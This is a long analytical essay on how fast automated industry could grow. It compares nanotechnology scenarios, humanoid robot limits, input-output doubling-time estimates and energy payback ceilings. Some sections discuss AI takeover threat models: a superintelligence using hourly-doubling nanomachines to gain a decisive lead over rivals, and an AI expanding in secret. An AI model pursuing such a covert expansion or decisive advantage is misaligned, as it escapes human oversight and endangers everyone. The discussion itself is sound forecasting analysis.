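Davidson and Hadshar used living things to estimate how fast an industrial explosion could eventually become. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit fly populations can double in days, and rats in good conditions take about six weeks. Bacteria may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, but they are physically weak and nobody can program them like computers. Rats are the more conservative comparison.

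Forethought settled on a doubling time of days or weeks. Even at the slow end of this range, a stock that doubled every six weeks would grow about 400-fold in a year.

Some readers thought this was too slow. Davidson and Hadshar had described their biological figures as an upper bound on speed. One commenter objected that this was like expecting no robot to outrun a cheetah, since an AI could presumably design something better than evolution had. One of the two agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, but said the figures weren't a safe lower bound either, because fruit flies may lack the abilities needed to rebuild an economy. The figures are best read as rough guesses that could be too fast or too slow.

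Another commenter suggested combining the fast reproduction of small organisms with the strength of large ones. An AI would breed fly-sized organisms and then merge them into large "biorobots" through something like metamorphosis. If 1,000 organisms of one milligram each doubled in number every two days, they would have enough mass for 10 billion 100-kilogram robots after about 100 days. The arithmetic is right, but metamorphosis changes the form of a single animal, whereas this proposal would merge millions of animals into one. Forethought's author raised this problem but agreed that the nanotechnology stage should include small-scale biotechnology.

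### From fast copying to a decisive lead

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that a sufficiently powerful AI might need only a short time, by human standards, to achieve molecular nanotechnology or something similarly rapid. MinibearRex (2012), in *Total Nano Domination*, summarised a related post by Yudkowsky for LessWrong readers. According to the summary, a small advantage in nanotechnology might not be enough to take over the world, but its owner could use it to get far ahead in building machines and so gain extraordinary power very quickly.

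This follows from the difference in doubling times. If two rivals start with equal amounts of machinery, and one doubles its stock every hour while the other doubles its stock every year, the faster one will have more than 16 million times as much after a day. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, tiny factories based on Drexler's designs double hourly, using sunlight and air, and group together to build large structures such as power plants. They think a lead of only months could be enough to defeat every competitor.

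Such growth couldn't continue for long on Earth. One kilogram that doubled every hour would become a trillion tonnes in about 50 hours. At the commenter's 100 megajoules per kilogram, building that much machinery would take as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in about six days, so the doublings would slow well before 50 hours. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a calculation by Freitas that self-copying machines could black out the sky in under three days, but say that the real limit could be anywhere from three hours to thirty days. Even thirty days would be very little time for a rival who depends on ordinary factories.

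The weaker assumption is that only one side has the technology. If several AIs developed molecular machinery within hours or days of each other, the first would gain much less from it. Its advantage therefore depends on how hard the technology is to invent, as well as on how fast the machinery copies itself.

### One laboratory and a few days

One commenter asked Forethought why an industrial explosion would include much of a "big robots" phase, since a superintelligent AI might find nanotechnology easier than clumsy humanoid robots and faster to improve. Another suspected that such an AI could bootstrap nanotechnology in a few days with one laboratory. In that case, most of Forethought's analysis of robot factories would be irrelevant, because the AI would want large robots mainly to help build small ones.

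The same commenter noted that the AI might not have enough computing power to simulate molecules accurately, and would then have to rely on hired workers and "clunky robots" to make more chips. But the commenter expected the first crude molecular machinery to solve this problem. The machines might waste energy, contain rare elements, and work only in a vacuum or at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. If they could still copy themselves until they filled a beaker, they could perform about a billion experiments at once, and the AI would depend less on simulation.

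This is a good account of what would follow if nanotechnology were that easy to develop, but the commenter offered no calculation to support "one laboratory" or "a few days". The crude machinery in the example can already make a wide range of precise designs and copy itself, so developing that machinery would be most of the work.

People disagree partly because they have different AIs in mind. The commenters imagine one that has already become vastly more capable than humans by improving its software. One of Forethought's authors explained that their note assumes abundant AI labour at about the level of the best humans, and nothing stronger. One can consistently think that the weaker AI would start with robot factories and the stronger one would skip them.

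Yudkowsky and Soares are more cautious than the commenter. They call it their "best guess" that a superintelligent AI could work out how to build advanced nanotechnology, because they see this as mainly a problem of thinking. They expect such an AI to think at least 10,000 times faster than people do. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they accept that the AI would still have to wait for some experimental results, but argue that better reasoning would let it run fewer and faster tests. Critics doubt this, and *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* also questions whether the chemistry would work.

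### What this view says an AI needs

Most people who hold this view claim that nanotechnology is necessary for the fastest growth, not for substantial improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares also think it would allow designs much closer to the physical limits than either biology or current industry, but they don't claim an AI would be helpless without it. The takeover story in their book deliberately leaves out general-purpose atomically precise manufacturing, and they say their argument would stand even if no such overwhelming technology existed.

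*If Anyone Builds It* allows that nanotechnology might not come first, because a superintelligence might find something that achieved its ends "even faster and more efficiently". The book predicts that an AI would have some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology. That prediction is more likely to be right than one about diamond machinery in particular, but it is also harder to test.

The commenter who questioned the big-robot phase could think of only two reasons for an AI to avoid nanotechnology: it judged the technology too dangerous or found it impossible. In either case, the AI would have to keep using large machines. The arguments from cells and from scaling imply only that those machines would take longer to improve its hardware, not that they would fail.

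## The view that physical improvement will be slow by any route

People who expect both routes to be slow mostly accept that AI will become very capable. They object that someone still has to build each new machine, run it and see how it fails before anyone knows whether it works.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes this case about robotics. It criticizes stories about an intelligence explosion because they usually have a powerful AI "solve robotics" without specifying which problems it would solve. It then names some of these problems and considers how much each depends on intelligence. An AI could perfect a new robot's design inside a computer only if simulations could answer every question about it. Otherwise, people or machines have to build prototypes, and the time each one takes will limit the rate of progress. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to molecular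 machinery, because engineers have millions of working robots to learn from but no molecular factories.

One reader of the essay expected much the same order of events as Forethought does, with people doing the physical work until robots can continue alone. But the reader expected a substantial delay before that point, partly because factories and power plants take years to build. So the two sides disagree mainly about how long the stages would last. Inference Magazine says only that the change "won't be overnight", which is compatible with the few years that many supporters of the robot view would accept.

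### Learning to move

The first obstacle the essay describes is a lack of training data. Language models learn from an enormous stock of text, but no comparable record exists of robots doing physical work. Practice is also riskier for robots, because a mistake can break the robot or hurt someone, while a language model that gets a maths problem wrong wastes only a little computing time.

An essay in Inference Magazine describes three remedies. Companies can collect more data, as Google did with an "arm farm" of robots that practised around the clock, though the farm later closed. They can improve the training method so that a robot learns more from each example. Or they can train robots in simulated worlds. According to the essay, this will probably help more with planning and coarse movements than with fine finger control.

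More intelligence would help with all three, though an AI that wrote a better learning program for robots would still have to test it on robots. A stronger reply in the same reader comments is that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours. An AI that learned as quickly as a person wouldn't need an enormous data set for every task. Of all the obstacles in the essay, intelligence would probably do most to remove this one.

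Money can also reduce it. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of its Optimus humanoid robots to practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). If 10,000 robots each practised for ten hours a day, they would gather more than 11 years of experience every day. But this requires thousands of robots whose hands and joints can survive the practice.

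### Hands, motors and batteries

Robot hands are weak for their size and have little sense of touch. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand. The hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kilograms, and the Shadow hand, which its makers billed as the most advanced five-fingered hand in the world, can carry 4. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, whereas a hand from the Chinese company Unitree has 94 touch sensors. Inference Magazine takes these figures from the blog Construction Physics.

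Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for decades, but fitting strength, precise movement and touch into something the size of a hand is much harder. A more intelligent controller could compensate for poor touch by relying on close visual tracking and moving the hand slowly, but it couldn't make the fingers stronger.

Actuators, the parts that produce movement, are part of the difficulty. Most robots use electric motors, which produce little turning force for their weight and work badly at very small sizes, because more of the electricity turns into heat. A gearbox can convert a motor's speed into force, but it adds weight and can wear out. ARIA, a British research agency, is funding alternatives. One group is developing layers of material that grip when an electric current squeezes the liquid droplets between them. Another has a rubbery material that contracts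 like a muscle, but only at very high voltage. A third is trying to replace the gearbox with magnets.

An AI could help choose the materials and arrange the magnets, and it might reject most bad designs without building them. Inference Magazine argues that it would still need experimental data, since a simulation is a poor substitute for testing a material under a month of heavy use. This is right, but it suggests a delay of months per round of testing. An AI could test hundreds of materials at once and wear them out faster with heavier loads, so a few rounds might take a year or two. A delay of decades would require many rounds that can't run in parallel.

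Tesla has had trouble with batteries, which Inference Magazine doesn't discuss. In July 2025, DIGITIMES listed weak battery endurance among the faults of Tesla's Optimus robot, along with overheating joint motors and short-lived transmissions. TrendForce noted that AI could make a battery last longer by planning more efficient movements, although the motors and transmissions would still waste energy.

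Batteries seem the least serious of these obstacles, at least inside a factory. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) reports the Chinese manufacturer UBTECH's claim that its Walker S2 robot can change its own battery in about three minutes, drawing on a second one during the swap. The factory has to buy extra batteries, but the robot can keep working. A machine that stays in one place can plug into the mains.

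### Robots at work in 2026

Humanoid robots are still rare, though it is hard to find out how many there are. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counted about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. But the head of a Chinese industry body, quoted by 廖 (2026) in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000.

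Most of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a humanoid. UBTECH sold 16,123 in those six months, but only 921 were full-size, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Smart Analytics attributes about 14,300 of the 19,100 it counted to AgiBot and Unitree, the two largest makers. That leaves fewer than 5,000 for everyone else, so its count must exclude most of UBTECH's smaller machines. On any of these counts, humanoids are a tiny part of automation. Factories had 5 million ordinary industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to IFR.

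Few humanoids do useful work yet. The IFR's secretary general told Reuters that research institutions and companies collecting training data had bought many of the 2025 robots, and that carmakers were trying out "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" in their plants. Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week in August 2026, about ten times as many as in the spring, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla has not published a count. It keeps most of the robots for testing and data collection, and those in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas.

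The best-documented factory job is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where a humanoid robot called Figure 02 loaded metal parts for welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts loaded in over 1,250 hours, about one every 50 seconds. This was real production work, but it involved only about three parts per car. Figure is describing its own product, and Assembly Magazine noted that the company didn't share data on how well the robots met its performance goals. In May 2026, IFR said it didn't expect factories to adopt humanoids en masse as universal helpers in the near or medium term. That forecast is mainly evidence about existing machines, since it isn't about a world with superintelligent AI.

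UBTECH's new factory in Liuzhou, China, is the closest of these examples to robots making robots. It opened on 12 September 2026, with a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year. UBTECH's own robots unstack, load and carry materials there, alongside human staff and more conventional automated equipment. The company hasn't disclosed what share of the work its robots do, and MixNews points out that the factory still needs people. Judging from the available descriptions, the humanoids mostly move materials for the people and machines that do the assembly. In the early 1980s, Fujitsu Fanuc was already planning for robots to build robots, so the slogan "robots making robots" is little indication of how close a factory is to running by itself.

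### Price and wear

Full-size humanoids are expensive, though perhaps not prohibitively so. UBTECH's 921 full-size robots brought in 590 million yuan, or about 640,000 yuan (a little under $100,000) each. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* gives a similar price, about $90,000, for Unitree's H1. Unitree's much smaller G1 costs around $13,500, according to Binder. He calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

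Binder's six weeks are about 1,000 hours of work. At UBTECH's average price, the robot would have to work for about 3,200 hours, as fast as a person and without repairs or supervision. Figure's whole deployment at BMW lasted little more than a third of those 3,200 hours. So even with perfect software, whether the robots are worth building could depend on how long they last.

In October 2026, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus wouldn't wear out after a month of use. He didn't say how long the robots actually last. A month is at most 744 hours, and on Binder's assumptions a $30,000 robot that lasted only that long would never earn back its price. Musk also said hands are especially difficult because the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does. Figure's most frequent hardware failures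 were in the forearm, where the company had to fit several joints into a small space without causing overheating.

Published failure rates are hard to find, so outsiders can't tell how quickly durability is improving. An AI could detect wear early and choose gentler movements, but it would need better parts to remove the problem. It could also have robots replace one another's worn hands, if those hands were cheap and plentiful.

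### Ten thousand parts

Making a few good robots is much easier than making thousands. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports from Tesla's investor call that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that its output depends on the weakest part of the supply chain. If each part independently had a 99.99% chance of arriving on time and fitting properly, only about 37% of the robots would have every part they needed. Real factories keep spares and inspect deliveries, but a few bad suppliers can still hold up an entire line.

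Tesla has had this problem with its Optimus robot. The Information described misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that couldn't maintain quality at high volume. Tesla calls Optimus its hardest product to scale up because no supply chain for humanoid robots existed, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Tesla had planned to build at least 5,000 robots in 2025, but Sherwood News reported that year that it had made only hundreds, many of them without hands or forearms.

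A better design wouldn't immediately fix this, because each supplier has its own suppliers, and a shortage of one special steel or magnet can delay all of them. The chips have an even longer supply chain. Governments can also interrupt the trade. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid robots and their components on security grounds, although Chinese firms make most of the world's humanoids. An AI might find substitutes for the missing parts, but someone would have to make and test them.

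Much of the knowledge needed for manufacturing also isn't written down. An experienced machinist may hear that a cutting tool is getting dull, or know that one supplier's metal needs a slower cut. Drawings and manuals leave most of this out, so an AI that had read all of them would still make mistakes that the machinist wouldn't. AgiBot makes a related point in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, calling building a prototype, designing a product for mass production, and setting up suppliers and quality control "entirely separate challenges". AgiBot was advertising its own success, but Tesla's difficulties suggest it is right.

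This argument is better evidence of a delay than of a permanent limit. An AI with access to factories could watch workers through cameras, ask them questions, and record the sound and vibration of every machine. Once it had learned to recognise a dull tool, it could share that knowledge with every other factory, which human experts can't easily do. AgiBot has built 20,000 robots, so at least one company has acquired much of the necessary skill without superintelligent help. But an AI would need people to let it into their factories, which would be much harder if it were trying to expand in secret.

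### Have machines only lacked a good operator?

Binder disagrees with the hardware objection and writes that "Hardware is not the bottleneck for robotic automation." People have used remotely operated manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. These machines did skilled work because a person controlled them. Industrial arms had the strength and precision for many other jobs, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. On this account, AI would do the seeing and thinking that human operators did for the remote-controlled machines.

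Businesses rarely use remote manipulators, but this is only weak evidence that the machines work badly. Binder explains their rarity by saying that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. This makes sense, because an employer who uses a remote operator still pays a wage and has to pay for the machine as well. The rarity is still some evidence, though, because if remote manipulators were nearly as good as hands, companies in rich countries could save a lot of money by having people in poorer countries operate them, and this is uncommon. Communication delays may explain part of that, but so may clumsy hardware.

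Binder's examples also come from jobs where people will accept slow and expensive work. A surgeon's machine can cost a great deal and get frequent maintenance, while a robot that assembles gearboxes has to be cheap, quick and durable. Remote control gives a machine human judgement but not the 17,000 touch receptors of a human hand, so operated machines are likely to do worst at jobs that people do largely by feel, such as pushing a flexible cable into a hidden connector or noticing that a screw has started at an angle. A skilled operator also can't prevent a badly made gear from wearing out.

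Binder gives two reasons why machines may not need humanlike hands. First, amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch, so a good controller can do a lot with a simple tool. This is probably the best evidence against needing such hands, although the user can still feel the cable pull and usually has another hand. Second, he expects factories to stop imitating human workers. Once machines do the work, engineers could fix a screwdriver directly to a robot arm instead of building fingers to hold it, and could redesign products to suit such arms.

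This second reply avoids much of the hardware objection, because most of the trouble at Tesla and Figure comes from fitting motors, gears and sensors into a human-sized arm and hand. An industrial arm can be large and heavy, draw power from the wall, and carry a tool suited to the job, and five million are already in use. But factories would have to change more to use these arms than to use humanoid robots. They would need to replace equipment and redesign products that currently depend on human hands, and many of the new tools would need testing.

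Binder argues that the tasks that might remain too difficult for machines would limit growth less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of labour. But if delicate handwork, repairs and inspection together made up a quarter of the labour, production could grow only fourfold. Binder expects AI to automate the remaining tasks before they become a limit, which is more plausible if the limit comes after a twentyfold expansion than after a fourfold one.

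## How fast factories could copy themselves without nanotechnology

If machines eventually did all the physical work in industry, including the delicate handwork, the speed of an industrial explosion would depend on how long machinery takes to produce an equal amount of machinery. Economists can estimate this for ordinary machinery because governments record what each industry produces and what equipment it uses. These estimates assume full automation, so they aren't evidence of whether or when it will happen.

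### Two rough estimates

Forethought's figure of about a year comes from two calculations by Davidson and Hadshar. The first compares the yearly output of American manufacturing with the value of its buildings and equipment. A $1 billion factory that made $1 billion of machinery a year could produce the equivalent of itself in that time. Forethought says that manufacturing added "$2.6bn" of value in 2022 using "$5.4bn" of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years.

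Both figures should be in trillions. Manufacturing's value added in 2022 was $2.28 trillion in 2017 prices, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis data in FRED's *Real Value Added by Industry*, and NAM's *Manufacturing Real GDP Grew in Q4 2022* (2023) reports an annual rate of $2.8 trillion for the third quarter. The error doesn't affect the doubling time, which depends only on the ratio.

Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the two years to "roughly 1 year or less". They think that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of robots and for slow construction, and that superhuman management could cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. The data support two years, but most of the reduction below that comes from an assumption about how well an AI would run a factory.

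This estimate is a little too pessimistic in assuming that new machinery sits idle until the doubling is complete. If each new machine started work immediately, the same figures would give a doubling time of about 17 months. But the estimate also ignores wear and assumes that manufacturing produces all its own inputs. Manufacturers buy electricity, ore and buildings from other industries, which would have to double too.

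The second calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would do three times as much work by running day and night, and that control by a capable AI would double that output. The robot would then earn $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Five months is too short a doubling time, though. The price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner expects to use the factory for many years. If owners usually spread this cost over ten years, but the number of robots has to double in one, the factory's share of each robot's cost rises tenfold. Most factories also take one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require building them within weeks.

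Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then roughly halves it because AI would replace expensive office work. Davidson and Hadshar make a small error in one step. They say a robot would earn six times as much in two years as in five months, comfortably more than a fivefold rise in factory costs, but it would earn only 4.8 times as much. Their conclusion probably still holds, because the factory is only part of the robot's cost, but the margin is smaller than they suggest.

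They put less weight on this second method and give two different results for it: a doubling time "on the order of a year" in the main text, and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Popular products such as solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled in number about every two years, while the world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double.

### Counting every supplier

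Binder's calculation corrects the main weakness of the first estimate by including suppliers, their suppliers, and so on. He described the method in *The AI Industrial Explosion* and revised the results in May 2026. The method uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. Binder notes that Leontief used them in 1945 to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

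The calculation has four steps.

1. For each of 398 American industries, the 2017 tables show how many dollars of steel, electricity and other goods it uses up per dollar of output.
2. Other official data show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry needs, and how quickly they wear out.
3. Binder removes the workers and adds robots and computing in proportion to each industry's wages. He assumes that a $30,000 robot running around the clock does the work of about four full-time employees, and that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, does the thinking of more than a hundred.
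4. He looks for the mix of industries that would grow fastest if it reinvested all its output.

The growth rate of this mix is the von Neumann growth rate, named after the same mathematician who studied self-reproducing machines. In symbols, a balanced economy satisfies

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. *Ax* is the output that other industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, and *gBx* is the new capital that lets everything grow at rate *g*. The matrix *B* gives the capital each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. There is only one growth rate at which the equation holds with every industry producing something, and no other mix can sustain a faster one.

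In a simple example, an economy's only product is machinery, and $100 of machinery makes another $120 of it a year. If production uses up $40 of this and repairs take another $10, $70 is left to add to the original $100, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.7 a year. With continuous growth, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, which here is almost exactly a year.

The real calculation gives similar numbers. The table shows how the result changes as Binder adds each complication, both for factories that run day and night with normal stops for maintenance and for factories that never stop. He expects an automated economy to fall between the two.

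| What the calculation includes | Growth per year, with stops | Doubling time | Growth per year, non-stop | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Plus delays in building and installation | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
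| Plus a share of output for consumers | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

"About a year" is therefore a fair summary for an economy that reinvests everything. Binder got comparable results from a simpler version of the calculation using data from other rich countries, so the answer doesn't seem to be specific to the United States.

In this fast-growing economy, construction would make up a fifth of output and machinery about a sixth, which is 16 times machinery's current share. Robots would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. So most of what the economy has to copy is steelworks, machine tools and buildings.

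But their price still matters. In Binder's revised calculation, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. He had written in his August article that such a rise wouldn't affect the growth rate significantly. A $30,000 robot that wore out every month would probably be worse still, because a factory would use up $360,000 worth of robots a year for each one it kept working. Tesla's trouble with durability could therefore slow an industrial explosion considerably, though the economy would still grow far faster than any economy does now.

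### Better methods and a slow start

The one-year figure is for factories that keep using the methods of 2017, which made sense when labour was expensive and machines had to last for decades. In later work, Binder allowed the factories to use other methods that engineers already know.

A mine without miners doesn't need offices, canteens, payroll software or vehicles with driver's cabs. Removing such things raises the growth rate to 0.88 a year, if construction is as fast as in the best existing projects. An AI could also run average plants more like the best ones, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and use more labour in place of equipment. With all four changes, Binder gets a growth rate of 1.28 a year, or a doubling time of six and a half months.

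Factories could copy themselves even faster using older production methods. Assuming free labour, the von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because companies have replaced workers with expensive machinery. This has greatly raised output per worker but lowered output per dollar of machinery. A 1947 steel mill that needs fifty workers and little equipment would suit an economy with cheap robots better than a modern mill that needs five workers and a lot of equipment.

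When Binder let each industry choose the cheapest method from five years, the growth rate rose as high as 1.84 a year, a doubling time of four and a half months. His central estimate is between one and two a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The upper end is less reliable because many goods have changed too much since 1947 for a fair comparison, and because he assumes an AI could remove all the time spent on permits and administration.

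Both the one-year and the four-to-eight-month figures apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The present economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, and converting it would take several years. Binder modelled the conversion while keeping consumption at or above its current level. In that model, energy production couldn't double within the first two years even if all remaining output went into growth. With half of output reinvested and an average half-year delay for new capital, energy production would take 4.3 years to double, and then 2.3 years to double again.

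Starting small would put an AI at only a moderate disadvantage. In a simplified model, Binder calculates that an automated sector receiving 13% of national income each year would double the whole economy in about five years. With only 0.1%, it would take about twelve years. The smaller investment buys 1/130 as much machinery at first, but the sector makes up the difference by doubling about seven times through its own growth. The calculation assumes that the sector can buy whatever it can't yet make.

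### How delays slow growth

A new factory produces nothing while it is under construction. To see what this does to growth, let *K(t)* be the amount of capital at time *t*, and suppose that each unit of it produces κ units of new capital a year. If new capital takes a time τ to start working, then the amount being added now depends on how much capital there was when its construction began:

*K′(t)* = κ*K*(*t* − τ)

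Suppose the economy grows steadily, so that *K* is proportional to *e*^(λ*t*). Substituting this into both sides gives

λ*e*^(λ*t*) = κ*e*^(λ(*t* − τ))

and dividing by *e*^(λ*t*) leaves

λ = κ*e*^(−λτ)

The growth rate λ appears on both sides of the equation because a faster-growing economy loses more from the same delay. Without offices and other capital that only people need, Binder's economy could grow at κ = 1.15 a year if there were no delays, doubling in about seven months. With a three-month delay, the equation gives λ = 0.915, so the economy doubles in about nine months.

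A three-month delay corresponds to roughly six months of construction. The first materials sit unused for the whole construction period, but the last ones go in just before the factory opens, so the average wait is about half the construction time. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so six months is fast but not unprecedented.

Delays in building machinery matter more as the machinery becomes more productive. If each unit of capital produced ten times as much per year, the economy would double every 22 days without delays, but about every two months with a three-month delay. If it produced a hundred times as much, the economy would double in just over two days without delays, but in 26 days with the same delay. Beyond a certain point, making a factory more productive helps little unless it also takes less time to build. This is partly why small machines appeal to supporters of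 nanotechnology, since they might take very little time to build.

### Energy as a ceiling

Forethought expects factories to speed up with experience. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times, and Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots' growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in their number. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first doubling took a year, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on. Any number of doublings would then take less than six years in total.

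Doubling times can't keep shrinking forever. Forethought extends the trend to a billionfold increase in robots, which is as many as 5% of the Earth's sunlight could power, and gets final doubling times of a few days in the conservative case, a few hours in the middle case, and less than a second in the aggressive case. A robot factory can't copy itself in less than a second, so the aggressive case mainly shows that experience curves are unreliable over such a wide range.

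A firmer limit comes from energy payback time, which is how long an energy system must run to deliver the energy spent on building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all the panels' output went into making more panels, the stock could grow by at most a tenth per day, doubling in about a week. An energy system with payback time *T* can't grow faster than 1/*T*. An economy that depends on it can't sustain faster growth either, because everything else needs energy.

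Using the same input-output tables, Binder finds that an electricity industry running on present-day solar power would take 1.6 years to pay back its cost in electricity, which limits its growth rate to 0.64 a year. An entire economy running on such a system would grow at about 0.48 a year, doubling every 17 months. A system designed to copy itself as quickly as possible could grow much faster, and Binder has sketched one.

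His panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over crops, that machines would roll out and staple to the ground. Two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, would capture the sunlight, each half a micrometre thick. A square metre would weigh about 100 grams. Everything would need to last only one year, whereas current solar installations last about 25, and much of their material is there for durability. If the energy supply doubles every few weeks, that extra material is wasted, because each panel will soon provide a negligible share of the total.

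Binder stores electricity for the night in batteries that charge by turning iron ore into metallic iron and discharge by letting it rust again. The ore costs almost nothing, but the batteries lose nearly half the energy put into them. Thin aluminium lines carry the power 1,000 kilometres. Building the complete system takes about 0.9 megajoules per watt of average output, and the system supplies that much energy in 10.4 days.

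The factories that make the panels, batteries and cables also take energy to build. In a slowly growing economy, this hardly matters because a factory spreads the cost over decades. But in an economy growing at rate λ, the average machine is only 1/λ old, so fast growth leaves less time to recover the cost. Binder estimates the energy used to build each plant and gets

λ(10.4 + 154λ) = 1

where λ is the growth rate per day. The solution is about 0.054, which means that the system could double in 13 days. Allowing for the time needed to process materials and build the plants raises this to 16 days. Even if materials spent twelve days in transit at every step, none of the versions he considered would take much longer than a month. So two weeks is the right order of magnitude for the ceiling, provided the components work.

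Some parts of Binder's design might not work. Companies haven't yet produced this kind of perovskite cell on a large scale, and researchers have tested the proposed battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, when it would have to last a year. Binder hasn't built any of the system, and he used AI models to help design it and estimate the size of its factories. His estimate of the copying time is still fairly robust, because the energy needed is spread across many parts, and doubling the amount for one or two of them wouldn't change weeks into years.

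The system would soon run short of materials, though. It could grow from about 18 terawatts, the world's current power use, to 100 terawatts in about 40 days. By then it would need more iodine than all known reserves contain, although seawater could supply more. Growing at the same rate, it would cover all the land on Earth in less than five months.

Most importantly, the calculation covers only energy. Binder finds that even if energy were free, the whole economy's growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, cutting the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. Machine tools, steelworks and other equipment would then limit growth. Trucks, robots and chips might be slower still because their supply chains are longer. A two-week energy system is therefore good evidence that energy needn't limit an economy to one doubling a year, but weak evidence that the whole economy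 could double in two weeks.

### What nanotechnology would add

Binder left atomically precise manufacturing out of his solar design and concluded that it would often make less difference than its supporters expect. A molecular factory that works at night still has to store energy, and chemical bonds limit how much energy a kilogram of battery can hold. If its power comes from a distant desert, it still needs metal cables. Placing atoms precisely doesn't remove these constraints, so an economy with ordinary batteries and long power lines would still take weeks to double.

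A nanotechnological system could escape this limit if it did everything locally, using sunlight where it fell and stopping at night. Its growth rate would then depend on the thickness of its solar collectors, and Binder can't rule out energy production that doubles every several days. That would be faster than in his own design but much slower than the hourly doubling that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

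Energy alone doesn't make hourly doubling impossible. In Binder's panel, the two light-absorbing layers take only about 7% of the energy used to make it, and the rest goes mainly into plastic, moisture barriers and staples. At the panel's average output of 40 watts per square metre, the absorbing layers would take about two hours to generate the energy used to make them. But they couldn't build anything, and they would soon fail outdoors without protection.

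A complete machine would have to be very thin to copy itself every hour. One of Forethought's commenters gave a figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram for making machinery from ore. At that rate, a one-kilogram factory that produced its own weight every hour would need 28 kilowatts. This would take about 700 square metres of collectors if they performed like Binder's panel. Spread over that area, the whole kilogram, including the machinery, would form a film only about a micrometre thick. Algae can double within hours, but they don't make copper wire or computer chips.

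Drexler's desktop factory avoids the problem by using prepared chemicals and power produced elsewhere. If these came from ordinary refineries and power stations, the factory could copy itself in an hour only while they could meet its demand, so its sustained growth would be no faster than theirs. An AI with a few tonnes of stored chemicals could still make several tonnes of molecular machinery very quickly, which might matter more to it than long-term growth.

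These results support the claim that factories need nanotechnology to copy themselves fast only if "fast" means doubling within days or less. Ordinary factories could plausibly double every year or so, and perhaps every few months, without atomic precision. It is much less certain whether conventional technology could reach doubling times between a few days and a few months, because no one has done a comparable calculation for all the machinery in an economy built from radically better conventional technology.

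### A machine shop at one-fifth size

Much of the advantage of nanotechnology comes from small size, and machines can be small without being atomically precise. An engineer commenting on Binder's work proposed shrinking an ordinary machine shop. The engineer started with a human-staffed shop that could duplicate its own capital in about a year. Working around the clock and using shorter-lived equipment reduced that time, but making everything smaller reduced it most.

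As with molecular machinery, tools one-fifth as large have only a fifth as far to move, so they could make their own mass in new tools about five times as quickly. The commenter thought most industrial processes would speed up this way, except for ovens, the spread of heat and electric motors. They chose a factor of five as a compromise and arrived at a doubling time of about five weeks.

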